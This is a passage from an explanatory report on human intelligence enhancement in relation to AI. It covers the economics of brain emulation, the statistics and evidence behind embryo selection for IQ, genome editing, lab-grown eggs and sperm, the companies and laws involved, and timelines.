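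Emulations will get cheaper, but so will other AI. An emulation has to reproduce everything that matters to how a brain works, including the control of breathing and balance unless someone can safely remove it, whereas AI developers can keep only what helps with the job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations, even simplified ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. It also expresses doubt that they would be clearly more trustworthy. A copied person would begin with human values, but she would live in conditions that no human has experienced, and whoever owned the computers could pause, edit or copy her without consent.

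An emulated person might also count as AGI. A single emulated lawyer would not meet the LEAP panel's definition, because she could not outperform good engineers and accountants at their jobs. A company that sold the services of thousands of emulated experts could meet it, provided they cost no more than five times as much as human labor. If a human professional costs $100 an hour, the limit is $500, so the price above would have to halve four or five times. A lab that preferred fast copies of its best researchers to the originals would have something very close to a Superhuman AI Researcher. Successful emulation could therefore be the event the forecasters are trying to predict.

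*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds that most of the value of emulation lies in one narrow case, where a global moratorium on AI lasts long enough for emulation to mature. The moratorium would have to come first, because emulation needs decades and cannot delay an AGI expected within years. Whoever drafts the moratorium would also have to decide whether it covers emulated people. If it did not, a developer could get around it by emulating one willing researcher and running ten thousand copies.

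## Embryo selection: how it works and how large the gain is

Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos. Several American companies already sell embryo selection, in which they predict each embryo's traits so that the parents can choose which to implant. This requires only a statistical link between DNA and test scores, whereas copying a brain into software would require knowing how brains work. Selection does not alter the embryos, so the couple gets a child they could have had anyway.

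In IVF, a woman takes hormones that make her ovaries ripen several eggs at once. The clinic collects and fertilizes the eggs, grows the embryos for about five days, and removes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, and a program adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to produce a prediction called a polygenic score. The clinic then transfers the embryo the parents prefer and freezes the others.

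### Heritability

Selection can only work on differences that genes cause. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences between people. The classic way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people:

heritability = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

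If identical twins' IQ scores correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, the estimated heritability of IQ is 60%. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues assume a heritability of 60–80%.

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that scores embryos, put up subway banners reading "IQ is 50% genetic", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That is a reasonable claim about variation in IQ across a population, but it doesn't mean that half of any one person's IQ comes from genes. The environment can also change a highly heritable trait, as the Flynn effect shows.

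### How a polygenic score is built

Twin studies show that genes matter but not which ones. To find out, researchers run genome-wide association studies, in which they read each participant's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ and count the copies of one variant at each position (zero, one or two). Then they test whether people with more copies tend to score higher. At the usual 5% standard, testing a million positions would produce about 50,000 false links, so researchers accept a link only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) studied about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence, each with a tiny effect.

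A polygenic score combines these effects:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant and *b* is the estimated effect of each copy. Suppose three variants change IQ by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 points per copy. An embryo with two, one and zero copies scores 0.4, and a sibling with one, zero and two copies scores 0.5. Real scores include far more variants. Nucleus's model for intelligence uses about seven million, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). Many of these variants have no effect themselves but are near one that does.

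The usual measure of a score's accuracy is R², the share of a trait's variation that the score explains. It is low for most scores. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites a study of scores for 813 traits, built from the DNA of about 269,000 British people. The scores explained 1.6% of the variation on average, while age, sex and ancestry explained 7.5%. Scores for intelligence explained about 5% in 2018 and have since improved.

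### Why scores work less well between siblings

An association study can pick up a variant that has no effect on the brain. A variant that is more common in a prosperous region with good schools than elsewhere will be linked to high test scores. Parents' genes may also affect how they bring up their children, so a variant that makes parents read more could raise a child's score even if the child doesn't inherit it. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* argues that many of the supposedly genetic effects in existing polygenic scores reflect such shared circumstances.

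Embryos from one couple have the same ancestry and would grow up with the same parents, so neither ancestry nor upbringing helps to choose between them. Only the direct effect of their genetic variants does, and researchers measure it by comparing siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that sibling comparison is an especially important test for companies whose whole business is to compare genomes from the same family.

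Polygenic scores can be much less predictive among siblings than among unrelated people. Emily Merchant writes in UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* found that about half of the predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families, compared with a smaller share for height and weight.

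A newer score from the embryo-screening company Herasight also lost less of its predictive power when siblings were compared. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), the company's researchers report that the score explained 16.4% of the variation in a reasoning test among unrelated people. In a comparison of 4,642 pairs of British siblings, its direct effect was equivalent to explaining 12.6%. A likely reason for the smaller loss is that the researchers left out data on education, since years of schooling depend heavily on family circumstances.

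Scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly of European descent. A variant that tends to be inherited with a causal one in Europeans may not be in other populations. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variation among people of color. Herasight's score did better, keeping 66% of its usual effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, although the second figure comes from only 136 people. The gain from selection would fall in the same proportion.

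### Deriving the expected gain

Suppose a couple has *n* embryos and implants the one with the highest score. Calculating the expected gain over an average embryo takes three steps.

IQ has an SD of 15, so if a genetic score explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, its predictions have an SD of 15 × √R² across the population. Embryos from one couple vary less. They differ because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, which produces only half of the population's genetic variance. The other half comes from differences between families. The predictions for one couple's embryos therefore have an SD of 15 × √(R²/2).

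The last ingredient is how far the best of *n* embryos stands above the average. For draws from a bell curve, statisticians call this i(n), the expected maximum in SDs. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The result is:

expected gain = 15 × i(n) × √(R²/2)

With ten embryos and an R² of 0.05, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × 0.158, or about 3.7 IQ points. An R² of 0.10 gives about 5.2 points. Doubling R² therefore raises the gain by only 41%, and going from ten embryos to a hundred raises it by 63%.

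The formula treats genetic effects as additive and assumes that parents are no more alike genetically than strangers. But couples tend to resemble each other in education and ability, which leaves less variation among their embryos than R² suggests. The formula also assumes that R² reflects only direct effects, that every embryo could become a child, and that parents select for IQ alone.

### How IVF reduces it

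A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos. Older women have fewer, because more of their embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. Karavani and colleagues put the share of such embryos at 35% for women aged 35 and 60% for women aged 40, so a 40-year-old woman with ten embryos would have about four normal ones.

Embryos can also fail after the clinic transfers them. Suppose each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth. A couple with five embryos then has a child from the top-ranked embryo about half the time, from the second about a quarter of the time, and so on. Among couples who have a child, the average gain is 57% of what the formula gives for five embryos.

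| Assumptions, each added to those above | Score with R² of 0.10 among strangers | Score with a direct effect of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten embryos, all of which could become children | 5.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Five embryos | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Half of the predictive power lost between siblings | 2.8 | 5.4 (already measured in siblings) |
| Each transfer succeeds half the time | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a more detailed calculation in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016). He found that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. When he included the losses of two real groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

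These are averages, and individual children would vary widely. Karavani and colleagues considered a favorable case with ten embryos, average parents and a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The selected child's expected IQ would be 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of R².

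| Estimate | Share of variation explained | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Branwen's ceiling for common variants, 2016 | At least 33% | 9 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 3 |
| Herasight's score, 2026 | 21%, direct effect | 7.4, from the formula |
| Nucleus's score, 2026 | 19%, direct effect | 7 |

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would have an SD of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which implies an R² of 0.5 in the formula. Karavani and colleagues object that this assumes the score captures all of the trait's heritability, which no score comes close to doing. But Shulman and Bostrom were asking what selection could eventually achieve, and even then they expected its effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

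Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain possible with the polygenic scores available in 2019. They used real people's DNA to simulate the embryos of randomly paired couples, then scored each embryo. The average gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. They expected the gain from ten embryos to reach 7 points once association studies included about ten million people.

Nucleus and Herasight have reached that figure with far less data. Nucleus launched its model, Vitruvian, in September 2026 and advertised "14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker reports that this is the expected gap of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without a test, parents would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so the gain is half as large. Nucleus's white paper gives a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five, which matches the formula.

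Both companies also adjust for the shortness of the British reasoning test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.61, so much of the variation is noise that no genetic score could predict. Herasight divides its correlation by the square root of 0.61, which raises the direct effect from 12.6% to 21% and the gain with ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. The adjustment is standard and makes sense for parents who care about ability rather than performance on one short test. It assumes that the genetic score predicts general ability and not just skill at verbal and numerical puzzles. Herasight checked this with a broader set of tests and got nearly the same answer.

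Further improvement is possible but limited. Nucleus says that its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If so, a perfect score based on common variants would explain about 31% of the total variation, and using it to select among ten embryos would gain 9 points, the same as Branwen's ceiling. A larger gain would require much larger studies to measure the effects of rare variants, which may account for more than half of the genetic influence on intelligence.

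### What anyone has tested

No one has measured the IQ of an adult who was selected as an embryo for a high polygenic score. According to Branwen, the first baby from polygenic screening was born in mid-2020. All the evidence therefore comes from models and from people conceived naturally. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still classed the technique as experimental for this reason.

Karavani and colleagues came closest to a direct test, although they used height instead of IQ. They studied 28 families with an average of almost ten grown children each, and treated the siblings as if they had been embryos from a single cycle. The average gain matched the formula. But the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five was shorter than the family average.

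Herasight has published the most evidence for a genetic score for predicting IQ. It tested the score on British siblings whose data it had not used to train the model, and then on 736 pairs of American children aged 9 and 10, where the direct effect was slightly smaller. Outsiders cannot reproduce the score because the company withheld the method as a trade secret. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The journal published it with a note in which the editor acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the figures for predictive power. The researchers also repeated their analysis with a score built from public data, which supports their general method but not the accuracy of their product.

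Nucleus says it tested Vitruvian on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, but its evidence is a company white paper. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker had found no ruling by early November. The service could still produce a real average gain even if it can't reliably identify the smartest embryo. The height score in the 28 families explained more of the variation in height than Nucleus's score does in IQ, but it identified the tallest child only a quarter of the time.

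Orchid, another of the companies, predicts health risks but not IQ. Herasight also began with disease, and its *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes within-family tests of its scores for 17 diseases. Selection may achieve more against disease than for IQ. Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites modeling in which choosing the lowest-risk embryo cut the chance of some diseases by nearly 50%.

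### Effects on other traits

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for IQ may also change other traits. Karavani and colleagues warn that variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked to autism and anorexia, and that breeding cattle and chickens for growth and yield has damaged their health. Any side effects of embryo selection should be much smaller than those in livestock, because parents choose once among siblings while farmers select over many generations.

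Herasight looked for such side effects among American children and found few. Children with higher IQ scores had fewer ADHD symptoms, fewer sleep problems and slightly fewer autistic traits. British adults with higher scores were less likely to have high blood pressure, even when compared with their own siblings. These results are encouraging, but the analysis of the children compared different families, so family circumstances may explain part of the pattern. The children were also only 9 or 10, too young for most cases of anorexia to have appeared.

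Parents who select for several traits at once gain less in each. If the traits are unrelated and weighted equally, the gain in each is the single-trait gain divided by the square root of the number of traits. A couple with five embryos who would gain 5.4 IQ points by selecting for IQ alone would gain 2.7 if they also selected for three other traits. Nucleus offers 35 predictions, and weighting them all equally would reduce the IQ gain to 0.9 points.

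Clinics already rank embryos by how healthy they look, because healthier-looking embryos are more likely to lead to a birth. A couple who choose by predicted IQ may have to pass over the embryo with the best chance of a birth.

### Price, law and professional opinion

Screening can cost as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Nucleus says it screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, as well as traits such as height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026). In May, the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had resulted.

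Laws differ widely between countries. According to Live Science (2026), the United Kingdom, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, though with loopholes. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues reported that China and Israel did not allow selection for traits such as IQ, and that the United States did not regulate the use of embryo tests. American companies still sell IQ predictions openly.

Professional societies oppose the practice. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening unproven and said that it "should not be used clinically at this time". Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence does not support the screening's accuracy, safety or clinical value, especially for complicated traits like IQ. The bioethicist James Tabery worries about children whose parents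 paid for intelligence and feel cheated when the children get poor grades.

The companies answer that they have carefully validated their scores and that people once condemned IVF too. Some philosophers go further, such as Julian Savulescu, who argued in 2001 that parents have a moral obligation to select the child with the best prospects. A couple who already have five embryos must choose one somehow, and a weak prediction is better than none if it costs little and doesn't displace a more important consideration. This argument is much weaker for a fertile couple who would go through IVF only to get the score, since IVF is physically hard on the woman and carries health risks.

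### The effect on a population

About 95,000 of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year come from IVF. If all of their parents selected embryos for IQ and the children gained 3 points (the estimate for a typical cycle with Nucleus's score), the national average would rise by 0.08 points. If IVF children otherwise had the usual spread of scores, the number of people in each birth year with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 115, from roughly 4,900.

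Wider use would make more difference. Branwen doubts that IVF could exceed about 10% of the American population, because it is so unpleasant. If IVF reached 10% of births, and each of those children gained 7 IQ points, there would be about 1,550 more people above 145 in each birth year, an increase of nearly a third. That would require nearly four times as many IVF births as today. With the best current scores, a 7-point gain would also require about ten embryos and no failed transfers.

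Actual use is far below either case. If 500 children have been born after selection for IQ and each gained 3 points, the expected number of additional people scoring above 145 is less than one. It rises to about seven if the parents are unusually able and their children would have averaged 115 without selection. Both figures are too high because some of the parents selected mainly against disease.

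The children also have to grow up. An embryo chosen in December 2026 would become a baby in the fall of 2027 and a 25-year-old in 2052. Better scores can raise the gain for later children, but those children will take just as long to grow up. Much larger gains would require hundreds of embryos per couple, repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory, or direct changes to the DNA.

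## Genome editing and lab-grown eggs and sperm

Parents who choose among five or ten embryos can only pick the best of those few. Biologists are working on stronger methods: editing the DNA directly, growing eggs and sperm from other cells so that a couple could have hundreds of embryos, and repeating selection in the laboratory before anyone becomes pregnant. In theory, some of these methods could add 50 IQ points or more, but each still has at least one essential step that has not been achieved in humans.

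### Changing letters in an embryo

The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA and a protein to cut both strands there. The cell then repairs the cut, ideally with the intended change. Early human embryos are bad at this repair. In Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, CRISPR mostly failed and sometimes caused the embryo to lose an entire chromosome. A newer method, base editing, nicks only one strand and converts a single DNA letter into another. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), embryos repair single-strand damage much better.

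Egli's team tried base editing on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for fetal hemoglobin. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that 61% of 77 embryo cells had the intended change in both copies of the target, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had no change. The two chromosomes that carry the target genes were intact in all 117 cells the team checked. However, seven of nine embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different versions of the gene. A clinic that tests a few cells from a mosaic embryo can't tell what the other cells contain.

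Those results are from the June preprint. By the time *Nature* published the study in September, the team had found some large deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR, and unintended edits elsewhere in the genome. Egli said that safe clinical use is not currently possible (AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026)). The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, an essay by two bioethicists about the preprint, adds that the team did not use the most sensitive method for finding unintended edits, so there may be more.

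These experiments changed two or three genes, while a large rise in IQ would take dozens or hundreds of edits. If ten edits are attempted and each fully succeeds in 61% of cells, fewer than 1% of cells will have all ten. Harmful edits are a more serious problem than missed ones, which only reduce the gain. If each edit has a 1% chance of harming the embryo, 100 edits have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Prime editing, which writes a short new sequence into the DNA, may eventually do better. *Efficient prime editing in two-cell mouse embryos using PEmbryo*, published in *Nature Biotechnology*, reports an average success rate of 58% per edit, with few errors at the target. The technique suppresses one of the cell's repair systems, which caused extra errors elsewhere in the genome.

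Editing stem cells instead of embryos could avoid the problem. A laboratory could make ten edits, read the DNA of the resulting cells, grow more from an undamaged one and repeat. After ten rounds it would have a cell with 100 edits and no known damage. The laboratory would still have to turn that cell into an egg or a sperm to make an embryo.

### Eggs and sperm from blood or skin

In vitro gametogenesis means making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. Only a few percent of the resulting embryos survived to birth, but the pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy young.

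The Californian company Conception is trying to do the same for people. It converts cells from a blood sample into stem cells, turns some of these into the precursors of eggs and others into the helper cells of an ovary, then combines the two into tiny balls of tissue called "mini-ovaries". Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) announced in June that early egg cells had formed inside them. These cells still have to grow to full size and halve their number of chromosomes, and nobody has fertilized one. *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (Raj, 2026) reports that when a woman asked whether she could stop freezing her eggs, the chief executive advised her to carry on.

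Researchers in Oregon instead removed the nucleus from a donated egg, put in the nucleus of a skin cell, and made the egg discard half of the skin cell's 46 chromosomes so that a sperm could supply the rest. About ten of these eggs developed into embryos that lasted several days, all with many abnormalities. Paula Amato, one of the researchers, said that patients would have to wait at least ten years (Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025)). The method also uses up a natural egg for every artificial one, so it could not easily supply hundreds of eggs. Claims of lab-grown human sperm have also appeared, but *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) reports that scientific and safety problems remain.

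The hardest part may be giving lab-grown eggs and sperm the right chemical tags on their DNA. These tags control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry different tags, and for roughly 100 human genes the embryo uses only the mother's copy or only the father's. Wrong tags can cause diseases such as Angelman syndrome, which severely impairs intellectual development. Reading the DNA sequence would not reveal the mistake, because the sequence itself is correct. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* identifies giving a lab-made cell the right tags as the main bottleneck for every method that starts from cultured cells.

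More eggs alone would produce only a moderate gain. With a genetic score as good as the best now on sale, the formula for embryo selection gives 7 points for the best of ten embryos, 12 for the best of 100 and 15 for the best of 1,000.

### Selection over several laboratory generations

Lab-grown eggs and sperm would also let a laboratory breed embryos with one another. Technicians would pick the best of ten embryos, grow stem cells from it, turn the cells into eggs or sperm, combine them with those from another good embryo, and choose again. Each generation would take months instead of 25 years. Five rounds at 7 points each would add at most 35 points, because each round would gain less as the embryos became more alike.

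This method requires several families, because a child produced by repeatedly crossing one couple's descendants would be badly inbred and could inherit two copies of many harmful variants. Starting with four couples avoids this for the first three rounds, but each of the eight founders then contributes only an eighth of the child's DNA, which many parents would not want.

Benson-Tilsen prefers to repeat only meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. A laboratory would put a man's cells through meiosis, read the DNA of the resulting cells, fuse two of the best and start again. It would do the same with a woman's cells and combine the two lines only at the end, so the child would have two parents and would not be inbred. He estimates that this would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months. The method still lacks a way to put human cells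 through meiosis and keep them dividing in a dish afterwards.

Chromosome selection skips the shuffling. Everyone has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one of each pair, more or less at random. If a laboratory could pick the better chromosome from every pair in both parents, it would make 46 good choices instead of one choice among whole embryos. Assume that the chromosomes matter equally and pass on whole. With *s* for the SD of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos, each choice then contributes a spread of *s*/√46, and taking the better of two gains 0.8 times that on average:

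gain = 46 × 0.8 × s/√46 = 5.4 × s

With the best current scores, *s* is about 4.6 points, so a single round gains about 25 points. Natural sperm and eggs could supply chromosomes that already carry the right chemical tags. Biologists have moved single chromosomes between cultured cells since the 1970s. But they have never assembled a full human set this way, and reading a chromosome's DNA normally destroys it.

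### The case for 50 points or more

Benson-Tilsen's overview estimates how far such methods could raise IQ. Raising a child's genetic score by *k* SDs should raise IQ by *k* times the correlation between score and IQ, also in SDs. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Ten SDs of selection would then raise IQ by 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points.

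He took the 12% from comparisons of unrelated people. If the score loses half of that predictive power between siblings, as older scores did, the gain falls to 37 points. Herasight's newer score, with a direct effect of 21%, would raise it to 69. The gain therefore depends much less on the quality of the score than on reaching ten SDs, and one round of chromosome selection provides less than four.

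He aims even higher, for many people 7 SDs above the average (an IQ of 205), because he thinks that making AGI safe requires philosophical work that no one now alive can do. On a bell curve, only about one person in a trillion would reach that level, which is far above anything that existing tests can measure.

In February 2025, the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman made a similar case for editing in *How to Make Superbabies*, a post on LessWrong. They argued that gene-edited children could have the raw ability to do Nobel-level research and live decades longer than other people. Their main quantitative point is that the gains from each edit add up, while each extra embryo to choose from adds less than the one before.

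A simplified example shows the size of this effect. Suppose 1,000 positions in the genome together explain 20% of the variation in IQ, and the better and worse forms at each position are equally common. Each copy of the better form then adds 0.3 points. (Each position contributes half the square of its per-copy effect to the variance, and 1,000 × ½ × 0.3² = 45, which is 20% of IQ's total variance of 15².) A typical embryo has two copies of the worse form at about 250 of the 1,000 positions. Replacing both copies at 100 of these positions raises predicted IQ by 60 points. Using the same score to choose the best of a million embryos would raise it by only 23.

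### What the calculation assumes

The example also shows the danger of extrapolating. Nobody believes that replacing all 1,000 copies of the worse form in a typical embryo would add 300 points, as simple addition predicts, and nobody knows where between 15 and 300 points the addition would stop being accurate. There is no experience of a score 10 SDs above average, since the highest natural score among eight billion people should be a little above 6 SDs.

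Genetic studies and animal breeding both suggest that most genetic effects add up within the normal range. Breeders have pushed animals well past that range, but they did it in small steps over many generations and discarded the sick ones along the way, which a single jump would not allow. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* raised this objection and added that side effects would take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen expects parents and doctors to stop after a few standard deviations, because a brain that is too large or uses too much energy would cause health problems.

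Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the effect, while embryo selection does not. Selection works even if a variant in the score is only near the causal one, because an embryo usually inherits both together. Editing the wrong variant brings no benefit and still risks an error. If researchers identified the causal variant half the time, the 60 points in the example would fall to 30. Repeated meiosis and chromosome selection avoid this problem because they move whole stretches of DNA.

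Side effects on other traits are also harder to rule out. Herasight found few at ordinary scores, which is reassuring for a change of 5 points but is weak evidence about a change of 50. A variant may also affect an embryo differently from an adult.

### Polygenic editing against disease

The most prominent scientific analysis of editing many variants at once deals with disease rather than IQ. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated what would happen if an embryo received the protective version of the ten variants with the largest expected effects on each disease.

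| Disease | Lifetime risk now | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The largest reductions come from rare, strongly protective variants. Almost everyone lacks them, so almost every embryo would benefit from the edits. For the same reason, five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about 5 standard deviations. No one has found variants, common or rare, that raise intelligence nearly as much, so ten edits for IQ would achieve far less. Visscher and colleagues still think editing could conceivably change intelligence on a large scale one day.

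The paper discusses its model's weaknesses at length. The model treats every variant as causal, although researchers know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. Assuming that the top two variants for coronary disease are the wrong ones lowers the predicted reduction in risk from 32-fold to less than 10-fold. The paper also warns that an embryo with a very large change in some trait might not survive.

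In the same issue of *Nature*, Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) replied in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* that the technology involves considerable risk for uncertain benefits. The two sides differ more in tone than in their view of the present, since Visscher and colleagues also say that editing on this scale isn't feasible today. The critics' point applies even more strongly to IQ. A family with a high risk of early dementia may reasonably accept some danger to avoid the disease, but editing a healthy embryo for IQ could harm its health without any chance of improving it.

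### Editing genes in an adult brain

In 2023, before they turned to embryos, GeneSmith and kman proposed editing the genes of adults. Doctors would pack a gene editor into a virus or a tiny ball of fat, get it across the blood-brain barrier, and change hundreds of variants in as many neurons as possible.

Delivery is the largest obstacle to editing adult brains. An embryo can be edited when it is a single cell, but an adult brain has 86 billion neurons, and an error in one per million would affect 86,000 of them. Repeated doses could also provoke the immune system. Benson-Tilsen's overview notes that many of the relevant genes act in childhood and are no longer active in adults. For example, 200 edits that each added 0.3 IQ points would add 60 points in an embryo. The same edits might add about 15 points in an adult if they reached half of the neurons and half of the genes still mattered.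 The overview's optimistic ceiling is 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

Gene editing in living patients has so far succeeded only with much simpler targets. In 2025 doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a severe metabolic disease by correcting one mutation in the liver, which takes up injected particles easily. Even for heart disease, where changing one liver gene can lower cholesterol, Ambardekar (2026) says in *Gene Editing Therapy in Cardiovascular Disease* that the treatment has not progressed beyond clinical trials. Visscher and colleagues doubt whether editing in patients will ever work for traits that depend on many genes, especially in tissue as hard to reach as the brain. No published experiment has shown that editing many variants in an adult brain improves thinking in people or animals.

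### The edited babies and the law

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because CRISPR could have caused damage that the girls would pass on to their own children. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. China then changed its criminal code, and implanting an edited embryo has been a crime there since 2021.

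About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. In May 2025, two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) again argued for a moratorium, citing unproven safety, unresolved ethical questions and a lack of medical need. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already use IVF and ordinary testing to find an unaffected embryo.

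Countries could still lift their bans one at a time. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India favored editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They suggest that governments might allow it for fear of falling behind. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo worries that clinics will open wherever the rules are loosest, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

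### The companies in late 2026

Attendees showed clear interest in editing for intelligence at a meeting of about 100 people that Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project held in June 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes the meeting and three start-ups that were then considering edited pregnancies, two of which have since closed. The table draws mainly on the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), which summarized a *Financial Times* report in October.

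| Company | Status |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money |
| Manhattan Genomics | Dissolved by March 2026 after a dispute between its founders |
| Preventive | Active in San Francisco, with nearly $30 million from investors who include Sam Altman |
| Origin Genomics | Active in New York; founded in 2026 by Cathy Tie, who also co-founded Manhattan Genomics |
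| Nucleus Genomics | Sells embryo scores and funds academic research on heritable editing |

Neither of the closed companies announced a scientific breakthrough. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company plans no pregnancies for now and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering a trial (Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*). Origin tests its editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and Tie told NPR that she is interested only in preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the companies are being honest about this and thinks their real business is improving babies. $30 million is a small budget for a technology that has to be safe for a person's whole life and for their descendants.

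### From first use to grown adults

Few experts give a date for safe use, and those who do mostly give a minimum. The table adds a year for IVF and pregnancy and 25 years for the child to grow up and finish studying.

| Method | Estimate | First use | First 25-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-made eggs | Amato: at least ten years from 2025 | 2035 or later | 2061 or later |
| Any heritable editing | Smith and Hunt: not for at least ten years from 2026 | 2036 or later | 2062 or later |
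| Editing tens or hundreds of variants | Visscher and colleagues: about 30 years from 2025 | About 2055 | About 2081 |

Smith and Hunt's date is a recommendation, not a forecast, and a company in a permissive country could ignore it. Visscher and colleagues estimate only when such editing might become technically possible, and they call its practicality highly uncertain. Their estimate also predates the embryo experiments of 2026, which led Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, to drop her earlier view that embryo editing was a non-starter. AI could bring the dates forward by speeding up laboratory work, and Origin is already testing editors designed with AI. Even if a clinic somehow offered a safe method in 2030, the first children would not turn 25 until 2056.

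Some of the children might contribute sooner. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for them to grow up, which assumes that unusually able teenagers could do useful research. But there would be few children at first. If regulators waited until those born in 2037 were ten years old before allowing wider use, the first large group would be born in about 2048 and turn 25 in about 2073.

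## Whether more capable people would slow AI or speed it up

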